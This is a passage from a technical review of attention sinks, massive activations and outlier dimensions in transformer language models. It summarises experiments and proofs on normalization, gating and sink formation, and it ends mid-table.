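The account works less well for the last layer. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) studied dimensions whose last-layer values are extreme on at least half of all inputs. Eight models had between 4 and 38 of these dimensions. Setting them to zero cut next-word accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia-12B and from 49.9% to 32.2% in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, whereas zeroing the same number of random dimensions changed accuracy by at most 0.1%. Zeroing the outlier dimensions in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B lowered accuracy by less than half a point.

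In five of the eight models, these dimensions raised the scores of common words such as "the" and "in" directly, through the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for each word. In Pythia-12B, 36 of them contributed about as much to the scores of the words they favored as the other 5,084 dimensions combined. These dimensions therefore carry content, although of a crude kind. Most of them were not outliers in earlier layers, so the result does not contradict the rescaling account for the middle of the network. It does mean that a dimension can be large on most tokens for reasons unrelated to rescaling the others.

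### Training with capped or replaced outliers

To test whether rescaling matters, Qiu and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens. They kept normalization but clipped the outliers so that no value could exceed a fixed limit. Training diverged with a limit of 100 or below, and a limit of 1,000 raised the loss by 0.006. Clipping did much less harm when attention had explicit gates.

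Clipping is far less harmful in models with explicit gates, which limits what clipping can show about residual sinks in particular. Clipping at 100 also cuts off massive activations on the first token, which exceed 1,000 in many models. Explicit gates remove much of the need for those activations, but residual sinks persist in gated models. Much of the damage in ungated models therefore probably came from disrupting massive activations and the attention sinks associated with them.

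Qiu, in *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, a talk at the 2026 ICML conference, calls outliers essential mechanisms for rescaling. The experiments support a narrower claim, that models benefit from some means of rescaling, because a replacement can make the outliers largely unnecessary. The replacement that Qiu and colleagues recommend is GatedNorm, which adds a small gate after each normalization:

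$$g = \sigma\big(W_{\mathrm{up}}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{down}}\,y)\big), \qquad y' = g \odot y.$$

Here $y$ is the output of RMSNorm, and $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ reduces the vector to, for example, 16 numbers, and $W_{\mathrm{up}}$ computes a separate gate for every dimension from them. The gates add 3.7 million parameters to the 2-billion-parameter model.

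GatedNorm lowered both the loss and the size of the outliers in models that already had gated attention. In the mixture-of-experts model, activations stayed small throughout training, without the early surge. The most extreme learned weight $\lambda$ was 0.73, compared with 0.004 before, which suggests that the network no longer had an outlier to suppress after each division. Average benchmark scores rose from 52.7 to 54.8, and from 41.7 to 43.1 in a smaller model trained on more text.

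GatedNorm also helped at low precision. Storing the larger model's weights and activations in 4 bits lowered its average score by 1.2 points with GatedNorm, 1.5 without it, and 2.8 with PreAffine. PreAffine moves the outliers into the normalization step without removing the model's reliance on them.

One variant of GatedNorm used a single gate for the whole vector, so it could change the vector's size but not the proportions among its dimensions. It reduced residual sinks about as much as separate gates did, which is consistent with the sinks mainly supplying a common scale. But its final performance was close to that of the model without GatedNorm. GatedNorm's improvement in benchmark scores therefore seems to come from adjusting dimensions separately, which a single residual sink cannot do through the divisor.

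Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not investigate why effective training needs rescaling. Chen and colleagues' gradient explanation may be part of the answer. Their experiments cover only massive activations on the first token, but the same mathematics applies to any vector with a large norm, so residual sinks could dampen gradients throughout the text.

### What a shared scale does to modularity

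When an outlier grows and rescales the other dimensions by a common factor, their relative sizes don't change. If one dimension was twice another before, it is still twice the other afterwards. A block that detects a pattern among the ordinary dimensions therefore receives the same pattern at a different strength.

At the model's output, this rescaling mostly affects confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) examines entropy neurons, which lie in the last feed-forward block and write large values in directions that the output matrix maps to nearly zero. These values lengthen the final vector, so normalization shrinks the scores of all possible next words together. This makes the model less confident but hardly changes the ranking of the words.

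To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed individual neurons in GPT-2 Small at their average activity. They measured the change in loss with the normalization factor free to change, and again with it held constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results hardly differed. For six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and for some of the six, most of the effect disappeared when the factor was held constant. Baroni and colleagues later removed normalization from GPT-2 Medium and found that three such neurons no longer had any effect. Entropy neurons therefore have a distinct function that researchers can isolate and switch off, even though they act through a scale that all the output scores share.

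In the middle of the network, a change of scale has more complicated effects because the blocks are not linear. Suppose a head's scores for two tokens are 4 and 2. Softmax gives them 88% and 12% of the attention. If an outlier halves the ordinary dimensions used to compute the head's query, and doesn't contribute to the query itself, the scores become 2 and 1 and the split becomes 73% to 27%. SiLU is also nonlinear, so shrinking a feed-forward block's input can change the proportions of its output as well as its size.

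Outlier-driven rescaling therefore weakens additivity, because the effect of one block's output on a later block depends on an outlier that a third block may have written. It does not by itself make functions inseparable. It could weaken conditional use if the outlier varied so much between tokens that many blocks became more or less active together. However, a common scale alone does not determine which block responds to which pattern.

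The loss of additivity depends on whether the outlier varies across tokens, and a large, steady outlier can even reduce it. Doubling the second entry of the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) makes the third and fourth entries 24% smaller after normalization. The same change to (100, 1, 1, 1) shrinks them by only 0.015%, because the outlier almost entirely determines the divisor. If the outlier stays at 100 on every token, RMSNorm divides the other dimensions by a nearly constant number, so their contributions are more nearly additive than they would be without the outlier.

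Some related outliers appear steady. Macocco and colleagues found that the last-layer dimensions favored common words by a similar amount whether or not the context called for them. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories*, studied five production models in which most token-mixing layers use a fixed-size memory instead of ordinary attention. Most of the energy in these memories (the sum of their squared values) lay along one fixed direction per head. After each head's own RMSNorm, this component acted as a bias and set the scale of the rest. Replacing it with its average over other prompts changed the model's predictions by only 0.002 nats per token. But this component rescales only its own head, and neither finding shows how much a residual sink in the middle of a transformer varies.

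Other nonlinear parts of the transformer may be a bigger obstacle to additivity between layers than normalization. Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, which uses a linear approximation to estimate how the output would change if an internal state were replaced with the one from another prompt. Contrary to their expectation, the method was no more accurate in GPT-2 Small without normalization than with it. They concluded that its errors probably come from the other nonlinear parts, which would remain even if no outlier changed the scale.

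## The case for modularity: sinks let each head switch itself off

The constant on the first token can also act as an off switch. A head's softmax weights must sum to one, but the head can still output almost nothing by putting its attention on that token, whose value vector is close to zero. The share of attention that goes there depends on the head's own queries and keys, so heads that read the same constant can still switch on and off at different times.

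### How a head can do nothing

A head can write almost nothing by attending to a token whose value is near zero. If it instead spread its attention evenly over a hundred tokens, it would write the average of their values, which is rarely zero because the values would have to cancel anew for each text. If it attended only to the current token, it would write that token's value.

Fesser and colleagues prove that once a head has a strong sink, a small value is the only way for it to stay silent. If the sink receives at least $1-\epsilon$ of the attention and the head's output has a length of at most $\delta$, the sink's value $v_s$ satisfies

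$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value. Suppose the sink receives 95% of the attention, the longest value has length 10, and the output is at most 0.1 long. The sink's value can then be no longer than 0.63.

They also trained a single attention head on a task that required it to switch off for some inputs. The inputs were random vectors, and the correct output was zero for those on one side of a fixed plane and the input itself for the rest, so a head that was always off would fail. Across the runs they tested, the head learned to use a sink with a near-zero value rather than cancellation. The matrix that compares queries with keys also developed one dominant direction, which is consistent with the head having learned to detect which vectors require a zero output.

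### The implicit gate

Fu and colleagues show that a sink with a zero value is mathematically equivalent to a gate on the head's output. Let $s_j = q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h}$ be the score of token $j$ for the query at token $t$, and let token 0 be the sink. Since $v_0 \approx 0$, the sink drops out of the weighted sum:

$$o_t \approx \sum_{j \ge 1} A_{tj} v_j = (1 - A_{t0}) \sum_{j \ge 1} \tilde{A}_{tj} v_j, \qquad \tilde{A}_{tj} = \frac{A_{tj}}{1 - A_{t0}}.$$

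The weights $\tilde{A}_{tj}$ sum to one over the ordinary tokens, so the last sum is what the head would write if the sink did not exist. The factor in front of it is the gate:

$$g_t = 1 - A_{t0} = \frac{\sum_{j \ge 1} e^{s_j}}{e^{s_0} + \sum_{j \ge 1} e^{s_j}} = \sigma(\mathrm{LSE}_t - s_0), \qquad \mathrm{LSE}_t = \log \sum_{j \ge 1} e^{s_j}.$$

Here $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the sigmoid. The log-sum-exp, $\mathrm{LSE}_t$, is a smooth version of the maximum and is close to the highest score when one token scores far above the rest.

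Suppose the sink's score is 5 and there is only one other token, so the log-sum-exp is that token's score. If that score is 2, the gate is $\sigma(-3)$, or about 0.05, and the head writes about a twentieth of its normal output. If it is 7, the gate is $\sigma(2)$, or about 0.88. The head therefore switches on when some token matches its query better than the sink does.

The gate also depends on the number of tokens. A hundred tokens that each score 2 have a log-sum-exp of about 6.6, which opens the gate to 0.83 even though no token matches the query any better. A head that should stay off in long texts therefore needs a wider gap between the sink's score and the other tokens' scores. Barbero and colleagues therefore expect this kind of switching to become less sharp as the context grows.

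No other head appears in the formula. The shared constant enters only through the sink's key, which is fixed for each head, so the gate varies only with the head's own query and the other tokens' keys. This is the main reason a common reference point does not force heads to act together. The formula also covers GPT-OSS, where $s_0$ is a learned number for each head that does not come from a token.

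The derivation assumes a single sink whose value is zero. If several tokens absorb unneeded attention, the gate becomes one minus the sum of their weights. Fu and colleagues mention DeepSeek-V4, which has a learned sink like GPT-OSS's but still gives substantial attention to the first token. They also warn that punctuation marks can attract attention while carrying information about the preceding text, so a head that attends to them isn't necessarily idle. In some heads, the first token's value is not negligible, since zeroing it throughout Qwen3-8B lowers benchmark scores.

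This kind of gate also requires one key to outscore all the others for every query where the head should be off, which is impossible if two of those queries point in opposite directions. Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, prove that the gate is possible if the first token's vector points away from the vectors of all the other tokens. They compared the start marker with 256 other tokens in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B, using prose and computer code. In the middle layers, the cosine similarity never rose above zero.

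They conclude that every head in those layers can represent any pattern of sinks. However, the proposition covers only the tokens that should attend to the sink, and doesn't show that the same head can keep the other tokens away from it. Massive activations may help create this geometry, because they dominate the first token's vector after normalization. If so, the network-wide constant helps make it possible for each head to switch off separately.

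### Heads as a native mixture of experts

Fu and colleagues compare heads to a mixture of experts because these gates set how much each head contributes. They call the mixture native, since it forms without anyone designing it.

The comparison with an ordinary mixture of experts is inexact because attention heads have no shared router. In a mixture of experts, a single router ranks the experts and picks a few, so choosing one makes the others less likely to be chosen. Each head computes its own gate, and all the gates can be open at once, so heads depend on each other less than ordinary experts do.

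Switching off a head also saves no computation, because the head has to compare all the keys before it can switch off. Barbero and colleagues make a similar comparison between sinks and mixture-of-depths, a design in which tokens can skip whole blocks, but note that sinks lack its efficiency gains.

The formula allows a head to switch itself off selectively but does not guarantee that it will. A head whose gate stayed at 0.05 on every input would also satisfy the equation, and the head collapse that Fu and colleagues report suggests that many heads are close to that.

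### How the sink's value drains away

Nothing in the architecture makes the first token's value small, so training must produce the value drain. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) studied how this happens in a one-layer transformer with a single head. They trained it on strings in which each character is usually drawn with fixed probabilities that depend on the previous character. After any of three trigger characters (*t*, *e* and the space), the next character instead repeats the one before the trigger.

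The trained head attended to the preceding character at triggers and to the start marker elsewhere. When the researchers zeroed the head's output, copying failed but the other predictions got no worse. When they zeroed the feed-forward block, the other predictions became nearly random, while copying remained clearly better than chance. These results are close to a double dissociation in a model that relies on a sink.

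Guo and colleagues explain the sink and the value drain as a feedback loop. On most characters, the feed-forward block already predicts well, and anything the head adds makes the prediction worse. Training then moves attention towards the token whose value is least harmful. As that token receives more attention, its value harms the prediction more, so training shrinks the value. Attending to the token then does less harm, so training moves still more attention there. In their simplified equations, the sink's score grows as $\tfrac{1}{2}\log t$ with training time $t$ when its value is small.

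They found a similar pattern in the training of OLMo-7B, a language model whose developers published many intermediate versions. In layer 24, the share of attention on the first token and the period rose quickly, then settled between 0.9 and 1. The values of these tokens shrank between about steps 10,000 and 100,000. Fu and colleagues propose a more definite order, with value drain first and the sink and its gate following, but they allow that the stages can overlap.

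In the small model, both kinds of prediction were nearly perfect after 1,000 steps, but the sink's score kept rising and its value kept shrinking long afterwards. The need to switch the head off may therefore explain why a sink forms without explaining how extreme it becomes.

The simplified equations have solutions without a strong sink, in which the first token's value cancels the average of the others. These solutions exist because the equations treat the mix of characters in the text as fixed. If the mix varies freely, a constant value cannot cancel the average.

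### When a sink is unavoidable

In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) turns this idea into a theorem about a trigger-conditional task. Each sequence starts with a fixed marker, and one later token is the trigger. Three coordinates of each token's vector indicate whether it is the marker, the trigger or an ordinary token. The remaining coordinates hold random content, except on the marker, where they are zero. The model must output zero at every position except the trigger, where it must output the average of all the tokens so far, including the trigger but not the marker.

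Ran-Milo proves that for any small $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error level $\eta$ such that every single-layer softmax model with an error of at most $\eta$ will, with probability at least $1-\delta$, give the marker at least $1-\epsilon$ of the attention at every position except the trigger. The error is the largest distance between the model's output and the correct one, over all sequences and positions.

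Ran-Milo's proof, given in full in an extended version, first rules out cancellation. The marker can attend only to itself and must output zero, so its value has to be tiny. An ordinary token in second place can attend only to the marker and itself. The marker contributes almost nothing, so the token's own value times its attention weight must also be tiny. Adding tokens to a sequence can only lower a given softmax weight, so the same limit, up to a constant, applies to what any ordinary token contributes at later positions without a trigger.

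Suppose the model often gives some ordinary token a considerable share of attention when it should output zero. The token's value must then be small. Because the content is continuous, there must be two such tokens that differ in only one coordinate, for example with contents (0.3, 0.8) and (0.3, −0.4). If either is placed just before a trigger in third position, the correct outputs differ by half of 1.2, or 0.6, but the model cannot reproduce this difference because both tokens' values are almost zero. The trigger's own value cannot fully make up for this, because it contributes only along one fixed direction, and with at least two content coordinates the proof can always choose a difference that lies partly outside that direction. The error therefore cannot approach zero unless nearly all the attention goes to the marker.

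The result for several layers is weaker. It shows, again with high probability, that at least one layer has a strong sink at one or more of the positions without a trigger, but not which layer. The proof treats the model as a plain stack of attention layers, without residual connections or feed-forward blocks. Ran-Milo's experiments with several layers and heads included residual connections. In a model with four layers of four heads, one head in the last layer gave the marker almost no attention, while other heads developed clear sinks.

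If the weights need not sum to one, the sink becomes unnecessary. Ran-Milo replaces softmax with ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, and divides by the number of tokens after the marker. The score between two tokens can then be

$$s_{ik} = \mathrm{trigger}_i \times (\mathrm{trigger}_k + \mathrm{ordinary}_k),$$

where each label stands for the matching indicator, 0 or 1. Away from the trigger every score is zero, and so is the output. At the trigger every token except the marker scores 1, which produces exactly the average that the task requires. Trained ReLU models also solved the task without sinks, as they had in the copying task of Guo and colleagues. According to Ran-Milo, the proof for softmax carries over to any attention mechanism whose total weight stays above some constant and in which an added token never increases the weights of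 the others.

### From the synthetic task to language models

The theorem applies only when a head must output almost exactly zero on most tokens and something that depends on content on the rest, and it does not establish how many heads in a language model meet that condition. A language model's loss depends on its predictions, not on any single head's output, so an inactive head could write a constant instead of zero if, for example, another head cancelled it or a later block removed it. Such a head would still need a sink, but the sink's value would not have to be small. The theorem cannot explain value drain in this case, because the task it assumes requires a near-zero value for the marker from the start.

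Súkeník and colleagues also object to Ran-Milo's assumption that any two tokens that can appear together in a sequence can also appear in second and third place. The proof needs this assumption to reduce long sequences to short ones. In a language model, a token's vector reflects its position and everything before it, so a vector from the middle of a long text may never occur near the beginning.

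The main conclusion holds despite this objection. Súkeník and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions they checked in trained language models, a head's output is zero if and only if the head attends to the sink. Their proof accounts for position, and they recover Ran-Milo's main theorem from a more general theorem.

They also point out that a head can stop passing information between tokens without outputting zero. If each token attends only to itself, a pattern they call diagonal attention, the head acts like a small feed-forward block. Diagonal attention is common in trained transformers, but sinks are even more common. This may be because, in their analysis, sinks require smaller weights under a wide range of conditions.

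None of these proofs requires a massive activation. Ran-Milo's theoretical models still need sinks, even though they lack the RMSNorm and feed-forward blocks that usually help produce massive activations. The necessity result therefore supports the view that sinks act as switches, but it does not show that a model needs massive activations to build them.

Sinks seem to form in different ways in different models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in GPT-2 to a learned bias in the queries, the first feed-forward block's effect on position information, and structure in the matrix that computes keys. Disrupting any of these weakened, removed or moved the sink. Other models lack at least one of these components but still have sinks. If softmax attention needs an off state, it makes sense that models with different components would all develop one, although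 a shared training bias could have the same result.

### Two heads that switch

The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B is the clearest small example of a sink used as a switch. It attends to the start marker unless the previous token is an apostrophe, and Barbero and colleagues compare it to an "if-else" statement. An apostrophe in the previous position raises the log-sum-exp well above the marker's score, which opens the implicit gate.

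This head is in the first layer, so it runs before any feed-forward block. The marker's small value must therefore come from its starting vector and the head's own weights. This means at least one head can switch itself off without a massive activation from an earlier block. But the published evidence for this is mainly one short sentence, and it includes no test of what happens when the head is removed.

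Guo and colleagues ran such a test on head 25 of layer 16 in Llama 2 7B. On Wikipedia text, the head attended almost entirely to the first token. On computer code from GitHub, its attention spread over many positions in varied patterns. When they set the head's values to zero, the model's predictions became much worse on code and hardly changed on Wikipedia. The sink therefore marks inputs on which this head is dispensable.

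The test supports conditional use and gives some evidence of separability, because the model can lose whatever the head does for code and still predict prose. But it is only half of a double dissociation, which would also require a component whose removal harms prose but not code. Guo and colleagues saw similar switching in many other heads and chose this one because its condition was easy to interpret. Comparing two kinds of text might show little for heads with subtler conditions.

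### Why switching off helps

Barbero and colleagues argue that models benefit from dormant heads because attention can mix tokens too much, which they call over-mixing. After many layers of averaging, the tokens' vectors can become so similar that the model loses the differences between them.

They measure mixing by how much a small change to token $i$ at the input can alter token $j$ after $L$ layers, and derive the bound

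$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(1)} \bar\alpha^{(2)} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(L)}.$$

A path is a chain of tokens, one per layer, along which the change could travel. Each $\bar\alpha$ is the attention on one step of the path, summed over heads, with an extra term when a token passes information to itself. $C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change. If a sink takes 90% of the attention in every head, the weights between ordinary tokens fall to a tenth, and a path with two such steps contributes a hundredth as much. This is only an upper bound, and its derivation leaves out normalization and treats the attention weights as fixed.

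To test the idea, they changed "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare and tracked the effect through Gemma 7B. When they removed the start marker, the change spread much further and attention became smoother. But in a small model they had trained with the marker always in first place, deleting it eliminated the sinks and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma relies on its marker in the same way, removing it damaged the model, and the wider spread may not be due to the loss of the sink alone.

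Their other evidence doesn't have this problem. The bound suggests that deeper models and longer contexts need more protection against mixing. In models of about 120 million parameters, sinks were nearly absent after training on 128-token contexts and became much more common as training contexts lengthened to 2,048 tokens, while the final losses were similar. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the first token at least 80% of their attention on average rose from 46% in the 8B model to 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. The number of heads below that threshold also grew, from about 550 in the 8B model to 3,500 in the 405B model, because the larger model has almost sixteen times as many heads.

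Súkeník and colleagues find that the argument usually holds, but not necessarily. If a head tends to reinforce the differences between tokens, denser attention makes the tokens more alike, because averaging weakens that reinforcement. If the head's output instead opposes those differences strongly enough, denser attention can make the tokens less alike. They rarely saw this second case in trained models, and in most heads the tokens became more similar as attention became more uniform. They also note that diagonal attention prevents mixing too, so over-mixing alone cannot explain why models favor sinks.

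Limiting over-mixing benefits the whole network, which explains why large models have so many dormant heads. It doesn't explain why a head switches on and off depending on the input, because a head that stayed dormant on every input would limit mixing at least as well as one that became active only for apostrophes.

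## The case that the outliers are by-products of design choices

Some transformers predict text just as well without a particular outlier. On a third view, the outlier is therefore one design's solution to a problem and reveals little about how transformers compute in general. If so, the shared constant and the off switch are both features of today's standard design, and neither is a safe basis for a conclusion about modularity.

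The main evidence comes from changing the design and training from scratch, which lets the model potentially learn another solution. Deleting an outlier from a finished model instead also breaks whatever the later blocks learned to do with it.

### Changing the normalization

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters many times, changing one design choice at a time. They report a training budget of 100 billion tokens, but the settings they list, 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens each, total 10 billion.

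They compared the models on three measures. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so a perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. The sink ratio is the share of heads in which some token in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 30% of the attention on average. The peak activation is the largest magnitude in the residual stream.

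The standard design, called pre-norm, normalizes what a block reads but not what it writes. Sandwich normalization adds a second RMSNorm to the block's output:

$$H_{i+1} = H_i + \mathrm{RMSNorm}\big(F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(H_i))\big).$$

After RMSNorm, no entry of a vector can exceed $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 in this model. Ignoring learned weights, a single block can then no longer add a value in the thousands to one dimension, and reaching even 520 would take about nine blocks. In a query-key variant of this design, only the queries and keys receive normalized input.

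DynamicTanh replaces the normalization altogether with a function that acts on each entry separately:

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta,$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are learned. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the tanh turns (100, 1, 1, 1) into about (1.00, 0.46, 0.46, 0.46). The last three entries would be 0.46 whatever the first one was, whereas RMSNorm would shrink them to 0.02.

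| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Peak activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, query-key variant | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The three alternatives cut the peak activation by 86% to 98% and predicted text at least as well as the baseline. Sinks remained in all three, so they don't require massive activations. They were most common under DynamicTanh, where heads still used the first token as a stable reference point.

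This only partly weakens the case for global dependence. In the altered models, no early block adds a giant constant for later heads to use. But the first token still attends only to itself, so its vector doesn't depend on the rest of the text, and many heads still direct their attention to it as a common reference point.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues interpret the query-key result as confirming that massive activations arise mainly to influence queries and keys, but it could have another explanation. If the values in that variant come from the unnormalized residual stream, a massive activation on the first token would give it a huge value vector instead of a small one. Training could then suppress massive activations even if they were useful elsewhere.

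Changes to ordinary training settings also moved the two outliers in opposite directions. Removing weight decay raised the peak activation to 12,275 and lowered the sink ratio to 33.8%. Doubling the amount of training text lowered the peak to 1,848 and raised the sink ratio to 63.3%.

Shrinking each head's vectors from 128 dimensions to 8 reduced the sink ratio to 4.1%, but perplexity worsened to 11.3. Much of that loss could come from the smaller total capacity of the attention blocks. Using 512 heads of 8 dimensions restored the original total. The sink ratio was then 11.0%, and perplexity was 10.7, still worse than the baseline. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suggest that a small head has too few dimensions to keep the sink's key apart from the other keys. These runs show that sinks depend on a design choice, but they don't show that a model performs as well without them.

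### Training without short contexts

A language model normally learns from every position in a text, using the same attention heads to predict the tenth token from the nine before it and the four-thousandth from the 3,999 before it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues instead computed the training loss only over a chosen range of positions.

| Positions that count | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Peak activation |
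|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4,096 (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

When models trained without short contexts, most sinks disappeared while massive activations grew, reaching at least eight times the baseline in three runs. The run with the fewest sinks had worse perplexity than the baseline, perhaps because it learned from only half as many positions per text. The runs that trained on positions 1,024 to 5,120 and 2,048 to 6,144 learned from about as many positions as the baseline and matched its perplexity.

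The researchers conclude that attention sinks are a by-product of training on short contexts. Many predictions depend mostly on nearby words, and a head can reduce the influence of distant words by attending to the first token. A model that never has to predict from a short context has less use for sinks.

However, they measured the sink ratio on 64-token texts in every run. In the runs without short contexts, the model never had to predict anything at those positions, so the same heads might still use sinks after position 1,024. Such sinks would also help explain the enormous peaks. Chen and colleagues propose that massive activations protect a heavily attended token from excessive gradients. This proposal fits poorly with peaks that grow as sinks vanish, but it would fit well if strong sinks existed later in the text.

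The results are also hard to reconcile with the over-mixing account. Barbero and colleagues found that sinks became much more common in models of about 120 million parameters as training contexts lengthened from 128 to 2,048 tokens. In the 7-billion-parameter models, extending the maximum context from 256 to 4,096 tokens while keeping the short contexts raised the sink ratio only from 42.1% to 46.0%. Model size may explain this difference. But if long contexts create the need for sinks, training only on long contexts should not remove them.

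### One sink, several mechanisms

If sinks are incidental, the machinery behind them should vary from model to model. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, which Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel published in April 2026, traces that machinery in the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Each head in GPT-2 adds a learned bias $b_Q$ to every query. A token's attention score therefore includes the term

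$$\Delta_j = b_Q \cdot (W_K x_j),$$

which is the same whichever token is attending. GPT-2 also adds a learned vector for each position in the text. The first feed-forward block turns the vector for position 1 into one with extreme values in dimensions 138, 378 and 447. In almost every layer, $b_Q$ and $W_K$ together give those dimensions the most weight, so $\Delta_1$ is very large.

The researchers tested each part on 300 texts of 40 tokens, drawn from ordinary language, mathematics and code. In layers 4 to 11, the first position normally received 56.3% of the attention from tokens in the second half of the text. The table shows how much it received after each change.

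| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Set the query bias to zero | 25.1% |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 28.3% |
| Give position 1 the vector for position 2 | 1.7% |
| Zero the part of $W_K$ that reads the three dimensions | 36.7% |
| Zero the part of $W_K$ that reads three random dimensions | 56.3% |
| Erase the first token's word vector | 56.1% |

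The sink in GPT-2 therefore depends on the position and hardly at all on which word is there. But none of these parts is present in every model with sinks. Many models with strong sinks have no query bias, and earlier studies found sinks in transformers without feed-forward blocks and in others without position encoding. In Sun, Canziani and colleagues' attention-only model, the sink ratio was 73.9%, well above the baseline.

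The training objective matters too. Sun, Chen and colleagues compared CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE vision transformers, which are in the same size class (ViT-L) but have different training objectives. They found massive activations in the CLIP and DINOv2 models but not in the MAE model, where dimension 927 was instead large on every token, as in a residual sink.

An explanation of GPT-2's attention sink doesn't carry over to Llama, which supports the by-product view of the sink's mechanism. But training produces a sink using whatever components a design has, and Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel take this as a sign that the sink itself meets a structural need of the computation.

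### Models with a built-in alternative

If there is such a need, designers can try to meet it directly. The explicit attention biases that Sun, Chen and colleagues gave to GPT-2 in 2024 were an early attempt. With $s_j$ as the score of token $j$, and $k'$ and $v'$ as the head's extra key and value, each head computed

$$o_t = \frac{\sum_{j \le t} e^{s_j} v_j + e^{s'} v'}{\sum_{j \le t} e^{s_j} + e^{s'}}, \qquad s' = \frac{q_t \cdot k'}{\sqrt{d_h}}.$$

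Adding an extra key $k'$ and value $v'$ to attention removed the massive activations, but adding a dedicated sink token at the start of the input did not. Every head still computes the sink token's key and value from that token's vector in the residual stream, whereas $k'$ and $v'$ bypass it. The experiment used only a small GPT-2, and the researchers left larger models and training stability for later work.

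GPT-OSS, the open-weight model family that OpenAI released in 2025, uses a simpler version. Each attention head has one learned number and no extra key or value. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the softmax includes this number alongside the tokens' scores, and the head then discards the number's share of the attention without scaling up the rest. This was enough to remove the sinks on real tokens and the massive activations.

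Other developers have since tried the same device. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model family that uses a learned sink, credits OpenAI for the idea and notes that it allows a head's total attention to fall close to zero. But *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a test in which the learned number absorbed most of the surplus attention in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others. Perplexity did not clearly improve, and the developers left the device out of their final recipe.

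One possible reason is that a learned number is less flexible than a token. The number is the same for every query, but the first token's score, $q_t \cdot k_0/\sqrt{d_h}$, changes with the query. The first token can also have a small nonzero value, which a head can use to write a small constant. The explicit biases of 2024 allowed both a query-dependent score and a nonzero value.

Gated attention has gone further towards eliminating sinks. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output by a gate that depends on the current token:

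$$o'_t = o_t \odot \sigma(W_\theta x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the token's normalized vector. In a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, the gate cut the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. The peak activation, averaged over layers, fell from 1,053 to 94. Perplexity improved from 6.03 to 5.76, while spending as many or more extra parameters on additional heads or experts brought it no lower than 5.95.

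The gated design also worked better on texts longer than those used in training. Smaller models with and without the gate scored almost the same on a long-context benchmark at 32,000 tokens, the longest length they had trained on. When the researchers extended the context to 128,000 tokens by rescaling the position encoding, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. They suggest that sinks adapt poorly to the rescaling, which would make them a drawback of the standard design.

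Qwen3-Next uses this kind of gate, and its sinks are weak. Not all newer models do the same. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examines ten models that process both images and text, including versions of Google's Gemma 4. In most of the models that use full attention throughout, a single text token received 62% to 77% of the attention from the user's question. The share was 10% to 22% in Gemma 4, but Gemma 4 has only seven or eight full-attention layers, and the sink still appeared in them.

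Another route is to use less softmax attention. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a hybrid in which three layers of linear attention, which keeps a memory of fixed size, alternate with one gated layer that can attend to the whole text. Qiu, Huang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with only linear attention, and therefore no softmax in its attention. Its peak activation was 510, compared with about 6,000 for full attention, and its loss was 1.933, compared with 1.964. The model had no massive activations but still had residual sinks.

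### The conflict over DynamicTanh

DynamicTanh should be a good test for residual sinks, because without a joint normalization one dimension cannot rescale the others. The two groups that tried it reached opposite results. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found no harm. Qiu, Huang and colleagues report that it raised the loss by 0.259 and made training diverge at higher learning rates. (The losses they list, 2.216 and 1.964, differ by 0.252, which still makes perplexity almost 30% higher.)

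| | Sun, Canziani and colleagues | Qiu, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 2 billion |
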